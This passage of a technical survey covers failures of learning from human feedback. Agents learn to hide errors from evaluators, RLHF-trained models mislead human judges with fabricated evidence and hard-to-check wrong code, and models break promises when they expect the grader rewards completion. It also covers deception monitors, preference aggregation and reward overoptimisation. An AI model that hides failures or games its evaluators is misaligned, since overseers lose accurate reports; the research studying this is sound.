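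Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. When the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there or to have hidden a failure. The evaluator therefore values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure.

| Plan | True average return, J | Apparent average return, J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
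| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF picks the third plan, although the evaluator would prefer the second if they could see everything. The incentive to conceal errors disappears only if the evaluator assigns a probability above 5/6 to a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues also show that J_obs would equal J if the evaluator knew which policy had produced each trajectory and reasoned perfectly about it. An evaluator who knew that this agent always suppresses errors would read the missing message as a sign of failure.

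### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To describe such failures, Lang and colleagues define two errors for each trajectory. The overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Write Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for their averages under a policy. Compared with a reference policy, π shows

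- deceptive inflation if Ē⁺ and J_obs are both higher, so that it looks better and the evaluator overrates it more;
- overjustification if Ē⁻ and J are both lower, so that it corrects an unfavourable impression at the expense of true return.

In the example, the third plan has an average overestimation error of 1.5 and the second has none, so the third shows deceptive inflation. The definition does not involve intentions. Overestimation also doesn't always mean that a policy is bad, since the evaluator can overrate the best policy too.

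Overjustification happens when the evaluator is too suspicious. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.9, the best plan is to stop after the drivers. That plan returns 1, but to the evaluator it looks worth 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. Installing CUDA with normal logging returns −2.5 and looks worth −2.5, so RLHF prefers it. The agent attempts an installation that will probably fail to show that it isn't hiding anything, which returns 3.5 less than stopping would. With a 10% success rate, no level of suspicion would make RLHF choose to stop, because suppressing errors always looks better than stopping.

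By the theorem, at least one of these failures must occur whenever partial observation leads RLHF to a worse policy. The theorem assumes that each state determines its observation. If π* maximises J but not J_obs, and π_obs maximises J_obs but not J, then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof starts from the fact that E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G for every trajectory. Averaging gives

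Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right side increases. The left side must also increase, which requires Ē⁺ to rise or Ē⁻ to fall. A rise in Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in Ē⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a bound. The gap between apparent and true return must grow by at least as much as the true return falls. In the first CUDA example, the gap grows by 1.5 and the true return falls by 0.5. The bound doesn't limit how far the true return falls, which depends on how wrong the evaluator's beliefs are.

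Evaluators can't always avoid the problem by answering differently, either. Suppose action a leads to an outcome worth 0 and b to one worth 0.5, while c leads to an outcome worth 1 99% of the time and to a's outcome the other 1%. If b's outcome and c's usual outcome look identical, the learner has to give them the same reward, whatever the evaluators answer. If that reward is higher than a's, the learner picks b, because b never leads to a's outcome. If it is lower, the learner picks a. No set of answers makes the learner prefer c, although c is worth 0.99 on average.

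### Evaluators misled by trained models

The best-known evidence from human evaluators comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which compared small models, with about 7 billion parameters, before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge the answer. In the other, the model wrote a program, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model they were judging.

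For the reading task, the researchers trained against two different reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other to general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
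|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin flip. The last column uses only questions that both models got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the increase. Lack of effort can't explain it either, since evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting. When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, those models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

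After training, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing fabricated evidence. Their incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Nobody had designed the training to produce this behavior. A detection method that worked almost perfectly on a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than chance on these models.

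The experiment fits the theory only loosely. The evaluators had access to the whole passage or program but lacked the time to check it, whereas the CUDA evaluator never sees the missing information. Both have to guess at what they haven't checked. If a correct output counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, approval corresponds to J_obs and correctness to J. A model that gets more approval and has more wrong answers approved, with no change in correctness, then shows deceptive inflation relative to the original model. The study doesn't show how large the effect would be with more time, more skilled evaluators or more detailed feedback than a single verdict.

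More recent evidence suggests that a model's honesty can come to depend on what it expects a grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares versions of a model from early and late in reinforcement learning, after giving copies of each version opposite beliefs about the grader. The early version broke an explicit promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded task completion, and 24% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The gap was much larger for the late version, which broke the promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify logs.

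Evaluators may also misjudge what will happen later. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this from partial observation, because a person can see the whole conversation and still mispredict the results of following the advice. Showing evaluators more of what the system did would not correct that mistake.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Lang and colleagues then ask what a learner could infer if it knew the evaluator's beliefs. Let the matrix B hold those beliefs, with one row for each observation, and let Γ be the matrix that turns rewards for states into returns for trajectories. With unlimited comparisons, the answers determine the true return up to an added constant and any element of

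ker B ∩ im Γ

This subspace, called the ambiguity, contains every change in the returns that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every observation. Unlike potential shaping, such a change can alter which policy is best.

A second installation task does not have this ambiguity. The agent installs Python and can then install a package called NumPy, which succeeds half the time. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message, so it looks the same as stopping after Python. The agent can also ask for a detailed log, which the evaluator dislikes reading.

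| Trajectory | True return |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Try NumPy without Python and fail | −1 |
| Install Python, then stop | 1 |
| Install Python, then NumPy without a message | 6 |
| Install Python, then NumPy with a detailed log | 5 |
| Install Python, then fail to install NumPy | 0 |

If the evaluator is 90% confident that silence means success, the evaluator values silence at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5. Standard RLHF therefore stops after installing Python, which guarantees silence. A learner given the evaluator's confidence level can calculate the true return of a quiet success. The returns of the two visible failures differ by 1, so installing Python is worth 1, and stopping there returns 1. The return x of a quiet success must then satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9x = 5.5, so x = 6. The learner now attempts the quiet installation, for an average return of 3 instead of 1.

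In other cases, knowing the beliefs is not enough. Suppose outcomes A and B look identical, and the evaluator considers them equally likely:

| Outcome | True reward | Another reward that fits the same answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | −10 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

A learner that settles on the second reward picks A, for a regret of 20. Standard RLHF would give A and B their average of 0 and pick C, for a regret of 8. Modelling the evaluator correctly can therefore increase regret unless the learner can choose safely among the rewards that fit.

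Lang and colleagues tested both methods on small simulated tasks, using an artificial evaluator and exact answer probabilities. The hidden-error penalty is 1, as in the examples above:

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's reading of silence | Standard RLHF | With beliefs modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Suppresses errors, regret 0.5 | Suppresses errors, regret 0.5 |
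| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Attempts installation openly, regret 3.5 | Stops, regret 0 |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops, regret 2 | Installs quietly, regret 0 |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Asks for a detailed log, regret 0.5 | Installs quietly, regret 0 |

The CUDA task is still ambiguous, because a success looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Lang and colleagues attribute the good result in the second row to luck.

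A learner will never know the evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that, when the ambiguity vanishes, a small enough error ρ in the belief matrix causes an error in the inferred returns of at most ρ · ‖G‖ · Q, where ‖G‖ is the size of the returns and Q depends on how well the beliefs separate different returns. For two options that the evaluator identifies correctly two-thirds of the time, Q is 981, so with ρ = 0.01 the bound allows an error almost ten times the size of the returns. A sharper bound for such simple cases reduces that to 0.18 times their size.

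The NumPy task shows why the separation matters. If the evaluator is 90% confident that silence means success and the learner assumes 80%, the learner infers a return of 6.6 for the quiet success and still chooses correctly. But if the evaluator is only 10% confident and the learner assumes 20%, the learner infers a return of 3.5 instead of 6 and wrongly asks for the detailed log.

For complex tasks, nobody forms a probability distribution over all possible trajectories, let alone one a developer could write down, so Lang and Forré describe an evaluator's beliefs by features, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security flaw. The return is a weighted sum of the features actually present, and the feedback is the same weighted sum over the features the evaluator thinks are present. If the evaluator never notices a security flaw in any example, every weight on security flaws fits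 the feedback, including a positive one, which would reward them.

A single noticed flaw can resolve this ambiguity. Suppose two programs are alike and both contain a flaw, but the evaluator notices only the flaw in the first and rates the programs −1 and 2. A learner given data on which flaw the evaluator noticed can calculate that the flaw lowers a rating by 3, and correct the second program's rating to −1. More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every trajectory are a weighted combination of the features that evaluators perceive in the examples.

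The learner doesn't need the evaluator's exact concepts. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model also works if it can represent every combination of true returns and feedback that the correct model allows, and has no ambiguity of its own. However, a broader model is more likely to leave ambiguity. For future experiments, they propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, since researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple linear patterns in such representations. The representations would have to capture both what happened and what the evaluator thought happened.

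### Checking the whole trajectory

Li and colleagues argue that hand-specified beliefs don't transfer to open-ended tasks, and instead try to remove the agent's incentive for concealment. They train a second model, the monitor, to read the agent's full trajectory and report any deception. A fixed verifier checks each report against the trajectory and penalises the agent for any deception it confirms.

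With a perfect verifier, the agent provably doesn't deceive in any equilibrium if a truly optimal, honest policy exists and the expected penalty for every deceptive policy exceeds what it gains from evaluation error. In the first CUDA example, suppressing errors gains 1.5 from evaluation error and hides a failure half the time, so any penalty above 3 per hidden failure is enough. The guarantee still holds with an imperfect verifier if its errors are smaller than half the score for a correct report and the remaining penalty is large enough. But the errors must stay below this limit for every trajectory and report, which is hard to check when the verifier is a language model. In experiments on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception more than the alternatives did, even when a weaker model monitored a stronger one.

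The theorem rules out deception but not overjustification. In the CUDA example with a 10% chance of success, a large enough penalty stops the agent from suppressing errors, but a suspicious evaluator still values stopping after the drivers at −4.4. So the agent attempts the installation openly and loses 3.5, without doing anything an accurate monitor could report.

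## People who want different things

Evaluators who see everything that happened can give conflicting answers because they want different things, but RLHF fits one reward model to all their answers. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe this model as the utility function of a "mythical" representative user and ask how well a policy trained for that user serves real users.

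### The representative person

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of reader. Each reader answers comparisons by the Bradley–Terry model, using the rewards of their own type:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
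| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Fitted reward, relative to short | 0 | 0.013 | 0 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, yet readers pick them 50.3% of the time over short ones and 50.3% of the time over long ones. The reward model therefore ranks medium first. Its rewards match the preferences of a reader who hardly cares about length, although every type of reader does care. Without a KL penalty, a policy trained on this reward model would always write medium summaries.

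The curvature of the logistic function causes this. Type B prefers short to medium by 3, and the other two types prefer medium to short by 1 each. Type B's difference in reward is more than the other two combined, but it moves the probability of a choice only 45 percentage points away from 50%, while the other two move it 23 points each, for a total of 46. If the link function were linear instead of logistic, the shares of wins would reveal the differences in average reward.

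With unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for every response, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores, named after an 18th-century voting rule. The Borda score of a response y is the probability that a random person prefers y to a response drawn at random from the data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the logistic loss, its derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which means that

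Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r̂(y) − r̂(z))

where z is a random response from the data. The right side increases with r̂(y), so a higher Borda score always goes with a higher fitted reward.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied this result to RLHF in 2023. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the learner's data, such as which type of reader is answering. Their method estimates a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score, so a developer can see where people may disagree.

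The Borda score depends on which responses people compare. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one type of person gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type gives them 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4. If the third response makes up 2% of the data and the other two are equally common, the reward model correctly ranks the second response first. If the third makes up 4%, the model ranks the first response highest, even with unlimited data. Adding a few paraphrases of the third response could accidentally cause such a change. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but the developer has to decide how to measure similarity.

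Such reversals also occur with real survey data. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 5,101 people's answers to a survey question about buying an electric car. The top answer in the Borda ranking was not the top answer for any of the three political groups, and a moderate change in the mix of comparisons changed the winner.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Disagreement can also produce preferences that no reward fits. Suppose that people rank three responses as follows, and always answer according to their ranking:

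| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | A | B | C |
| 30% | B | C | A |
| 30% | C | A | B |
| 10% | C | B | A |

Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Any reward must contradict at least one of these majorities. If all pairs are equally common in the data, C has the highest Borda score and RLHF favours it, although 60% of people prefer B to C.

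The von Neumann winner is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy, counting ties as half a win. In the example, it gives A 25% of the time, B 50% and C 25%. Against a policy that always gives A, it wins with probability

0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.5

and it also ties with B and with C. Voting theorists call such a policy a maximal lottery. If one response beats every other by a majority, the von Neumann winner always gives that response.

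A von Neumann winner is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each choose a policy. A person compares one response from each policy, and the player whose response is preferred earns a point. The rules are the same for both players, so an equilibrium strategy earns at least half a point on average against any opponent. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the game has an equilibrium, and therefore a von Neumann winner, when the number of possible responses is finite.

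Wang and colleagues show how to find the winner in tasks with many steps when people's preferences depend only on the final state. Two copies of a learning algorithm play against each other, and the copy whose result a person prefers gets a reward of 1 while the other gets 0. Each copy's rewards depend on what the other does, so the algorithm needs low regret even when an adversary chooses the rewards. If each copy does nearly as well as its best fixed policy would have done, their average policies are close to an equilibrium. If each copy's regret is at most √K over K rounds, 1,600 rounds are enough to find a policy that no other policy beats more than 55% of the time. Realistic regret bounds have larger constants and would require more rounds.

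In 2023, Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which applies this idea to language models. It fits a model of pairwise preferences instead of a reward model, then trains the policy against versions of itself.

Single-policy coverage is not enough to find a von Neumann winner from a fixed dataset, as the two earlier cases from Huang and colleagues showed. They also prove that a self-play version of χPO succeeds under a stronger condition. For any policy the learner might choose, the data must cover some opponent that does almost as well against it as the strongest opponent would. This condition is still weaker than covering every policy.

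### How much average utility people lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the cost of disagreement by distortion, a concept from voting theory. Each person assigns every response a utility u between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Here β measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. The distortion of a method, with unlimited comparisons, is

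the largest value, over all populations, of (best achievable average utility) / (average utility of the learned policy)

A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best policy. If each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses. The bound is 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.53 for β = 5, and it grows like β/2.

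The proof uses a population whose comparisons don't show which response is best. Let β = 5, and suppose 19.9% of people assign one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The rest assign the special response 0 and every other response 0.1. People then split 50–50 on every pair, so a learner guessing among many responses will almost always miss the special one. Its average utility is 0.20, about 2.5 times the 0.08 average of each other response. This ratio approaches 2.53 as the majority's 0.1 shrinks towards zero, if the minority's share is adjusted to keep the split even.

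The bound equals the ratio of two slopes of the logistic function. The slope is 0.25 at zero and averages 0.099 between 0 and 5. Per unit of utility, a weak preference can therefore affect the choice probabilities 2.53 times as much as a strong one.

Several answers from the same person can reveal more than a single answer. In the example, a person who picks the special response over one alternative is unusually likely to pick it over another. Gölz and colleagues extend their bound to this case only for methods that rarely choose a response that would lose a majority vote against every other response. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole mix of types, under assumptions about how utilities depend on known features.

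Nash learning achieves the bound exactly. The proof starts from an inequality that holds for any utilities u and v between 0 and 1:

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β

Let u be the utility of a response from the von Neumann winner, and v that of a response from the policy with the highest average utility. The von Neumann winner wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero on average. The average of u is therefore at least 4ℓ times the average of v, which gives the bound of 1/(4ℓ) above. The argument still holds under a KL limit if the limit applies to both players and the benchmark is the best policy within it. It also holds for any mix of compared pairs, as long as every pair appears.

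Nash learning can still miss the option with the highest average reward. In the summary example, medium beats each of the other lengths 50.3% of the time, so Nash learning also picks medium, and readers get an average reward of 1 instead of 1.33.

### When RLHF does much worse

Without a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF is at least about β when β is large, or twice the optimum. It is at most the square of the optimal bound, which is 6.4 for β = 5. With a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues prove that it can grow exponentially with β. This population, again with β = 5, follows their construction:

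| Response | Utility for 97% of people | Utility for 3% of people | Average utility | Chosen over c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

Suppose c makes up 99% of the responses in the data. Nearly all the evidence about a and b then comes from comparisons with c, so b gets the higher fitted reward. People prefer a to b 71% of the time, but direct comparisons between a and b are too rare to change the ranking.

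This does no harm if the policy can choose c. But suppose the reference policy almost never gives c and gives a and b equally often, and the KL divergence may not exceed log 2. The policy can then move nearly all its probability to a or to b, but it can barely raise the probability of c. RLHF chooses b, which lowers average utility by a factor of 6.5. In a similar population with β = 10, the factor is about 500.

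DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this setting. If the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large for any given β.

Haghtalab also co-wrote a reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which shows that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the data and the reference policy, not from RLHF itself. In a representative range of KL penalties, a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards has distortion of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. Here B is a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities in the data and under the reference policy, so a ratio of a million gives a B of only about 14. If the two distributions match, the distortion is of order β, which is optimal up to a constant factor.

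The two papers are compatible because, in the bad example, c is far more common in the data than under the reference policy. Developers avoid this mismatch if they collect comparisons of the reference policy's own responses, but they may not if they reuse comparisons of other models' responses.

Even then, RLHF need not maximise average utility. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers how average utility would change if a given source of training data got slightly more weight. At the RLHF solution, these effects average to zero across sources. Under the best weighting, each effect would be zero, so a developer who could measure these effects might improve the policy by reweighting the data.

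All these distortion bounds assume that everyone has the same β, that the people who answer are a random sample of users, and that nobody misreports to gain influence. They also depend on where zero is set on the utility scale. Adding 1 to every utility in the example with the special response would change nobody's choices, but the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.1.

### Guarantees for separate groups

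A policy can do well on average and still give one group nothing. This can happen in the example with the special response, where every other response is worth 0 to the minority. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. Their algorithm achieves the optimal distortion bound for every group on a given list at once, even if the groups overlap. Each group's benchmark is the best single policy for that group.

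If the members of a group share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the summary example, a system with access to each reader's type could give everyone their favourite length, which would raise the average reward from 1.33 to 3.

The developer has to list the groups in advance and observe which group each user belongs to, both in training and in use. The theorem also covers only one prompt. The number of comparisons it requires grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. With four responses, ten groups and 100,000 comparisons, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence only that no fixed policy beats the learned one more than 75% of the time within a group that makes up 10% of users. The method did much better in an experiment based on people's ratings of four coffees. The distortion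 in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

### Why average utility?

Distortion uses average utility as its standard, but the theorems do not show that this standard is right. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, is higher for the first because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

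*The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies adding up users' utilities by appealing to widely accepted axioms. In the best-known argument of this kind, from 1955, John Harsanyi assumed that individuals and society all follow the standard axioms of choice under uncertainty, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Society must then maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. The argument doesn't determine how much weight each person should get.

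Shirali and colleagues give a different reason, based on what comparisons can reveal. Suppose one person assigns responses x and y utilities of 0 and 3, and another assigns them 3 and 1. A rule that helps whoever is worst off picks y, since the lowest utility is 1 under y and 0 under x. Now subtract 2 from both of the second person's utilities. Everyone's choices stay the same, so comparisons can't detect the change, but the rule now picks x because the lowest utility under y is −1. The average favours y in both cases. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums avoid this problem, and they consider equal weights the natural choice.

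This shows that comparisons alone can't support the other rules, not that those rules are wrong. A developer who wanted to protect the worst-off would need other evidence about how well off people are. Averages need such evidence too, because assuming a common β means treating consistent answers as a sign of strong preferences. If two people care equally about a response but one answers carelessly, that person's preferences will seem weaker and count for less.

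## Hard optimisation of an imperfect reward

A developer has to decide how far to optimise a reward model. In overoptimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising during training while the true reward falls. This can happen even if the reward model is right on average, because optimisation favours responses that the model overrates, as described earlier.

### The original measurements

Tracking the true reward during training would take a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they treated as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels.

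They optimised each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gain in true reward:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
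- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the methods and between proxies. Under best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to that level at e ≈ 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

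Larger proxies led to higher true rewards, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, and its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Policies at the same divergence had the same true reward with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty acted only like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may depend on their training settings.

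*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model. The stand-in reward leaves out one source of error, because people sometimes misjudge a response by their own standards and the stand-in never does.

### How much data supports how much optimisation

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and fitted much smaller proxies to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached, with n up to 8,192.

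This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. Those results hardly distinguish the two logarithmic formulas, but tests on larger proxies with noiseless labels favoured √(log M).

The formula comes from a model in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy with KL divergence K can gain more than

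σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. The limit from K holds because a policy at that divergence can't raise the mean of a normal variable by more than σ√(2K). The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the learner knows nothing about the others. The largest of N normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. With p = 1 and no limit on K, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow in step with log(pM).

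This theory explains why gains level off, but not why the true reward falls. The proof assumes that the proxy is the average true reward given all the data, which isn't the case for real reward models. Under this assumption, every policy's expected true reward equals its expected proxy reward, so optimising the proxy further does no harm. The theory also treats responses as unrelated, so it leaves out generalisation, which produced all the measured gains in the experiment because every test prompt was new.

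Optimising a proxy can also leave the true reward roughly unchanged rather than lowering it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. The proxy rose steadily from −0.5 and averaged 1.02 in the second half of training. The true reward stayed near zero throughout, averaging 0.03 in the second half.

### Rare but enormous errors

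Random error alone does not always cause overoptimisation. Suppose the score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normal with equal variance. A response that scores 4 points above the mean then has a true reward 2 points above the mean, on average. Harder selection always raises the expected true reward, by half as much as it raises the score.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this depends on the tail of the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than that of any exponential distribution. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence.

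Suppose the error exceeds t with probability t⁻² under the reference policy. Errors above a million then have probability 10⁻¹². If a new policy produces such outputs with probability 0.001, its proxy reward rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. The KL divergence is

0.001 · log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.02

With standard normal error, the same divergence would allow a gain of at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2. More extreme outputs raise the proxy even more per unit of divergence. For example, giving errors above a billion a probability of 0.00001 raises the proxy by at least 10,000 at a KL divergence of only 0.0003.

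The true reward hardly changes in either case. If it is standard normal under the reference policy, a KL divergence of 0.02 can move its average by at most 0.2 in either direction. A KL penalty doesn't help, because the gain in proxy reward exceeds the penalty for every value of β. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty, training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence.

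If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty instead raises the true reward without limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the cases in between, where optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful as the tail of the error becomes heavier relative to that of the goal.

Independence matters as much as the tail. In another of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the true reward is standard normal. The error is zero except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The proxy is therefore right on average at every level of true reward, and its error is light-tailed. Yet the average true reward is 0.74 among responses that score at least 1, and only 0.32 among those that score at least 4. Most of the highest scores go to mediocre responses with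 lucky errors. At extreme thresholds the average approaches 1, whereas with independent errors it would grow without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among mediocre responses the better ones need less luck.)

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13, a far smaller gain relative to the divergence than in the heavy-tailed example.

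These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings. If so, heavy tails don't explain the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on the true reward, as in the example with mediocre responses.

### Rewards that leave something out

Errors can also be systematic, as when a reward omits something that people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has L attributes, all of which people value, but the reward includes fewer than L of them. Resources are limited, so nobody can increase every attribute at once.

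Suppose people value a + b, the reward is a alone, and resources limit the attributes to eᵃ + eᵇ ≤ 2. A system that uses all available resources then moves through states like these:

| Rewarded attribute a | Omitted attribute b | What people value, a + b |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −1.73 | −1.13 |
| 0.69 | −5.07 | −4.38 |

Optimisation helps at first because the system starts with too little a. Later, each small increase in a requires a larger reduction in b. The reward can never exceed 0.693, but the loss has no limit unless b has a minimum.

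Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds generally under two conditions. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad. (Formally, for every level u, the possible states with utility at least u must form a closed and bounded set.) Second, some attribute the reward omits must be able to fall far enough. Then optimising any continuous reward that increases in the attributes it mentions eventually pushes utility below any chosen level.

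The proof starts from the state with the highest reward among those with utility at least u. Slightly reducing an omitted attribute frees resources for a rewarded one, so another possible state has a higher reward. The states with the highest reward overall must therefore have utility below u. If the first condition fails, eventual loss is no longer guaranteed, because some incomplete reward lets the system keep returning to good states while the reward rises.

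The model rests on two pessimistic assumptions, that the system optimises forever and that the reward never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can gain if the system leaves the omitted attributes alone. People can also gain by regularly updating the reward to include whatever currently matters most, provided the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for them to react.

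In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a fixed reward needs to be safe. Their agent knows its environment, and its reward depends only on outcomes. They define a catastrophe as doing clearly worse than a policy chosen with no information. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the reward contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes.

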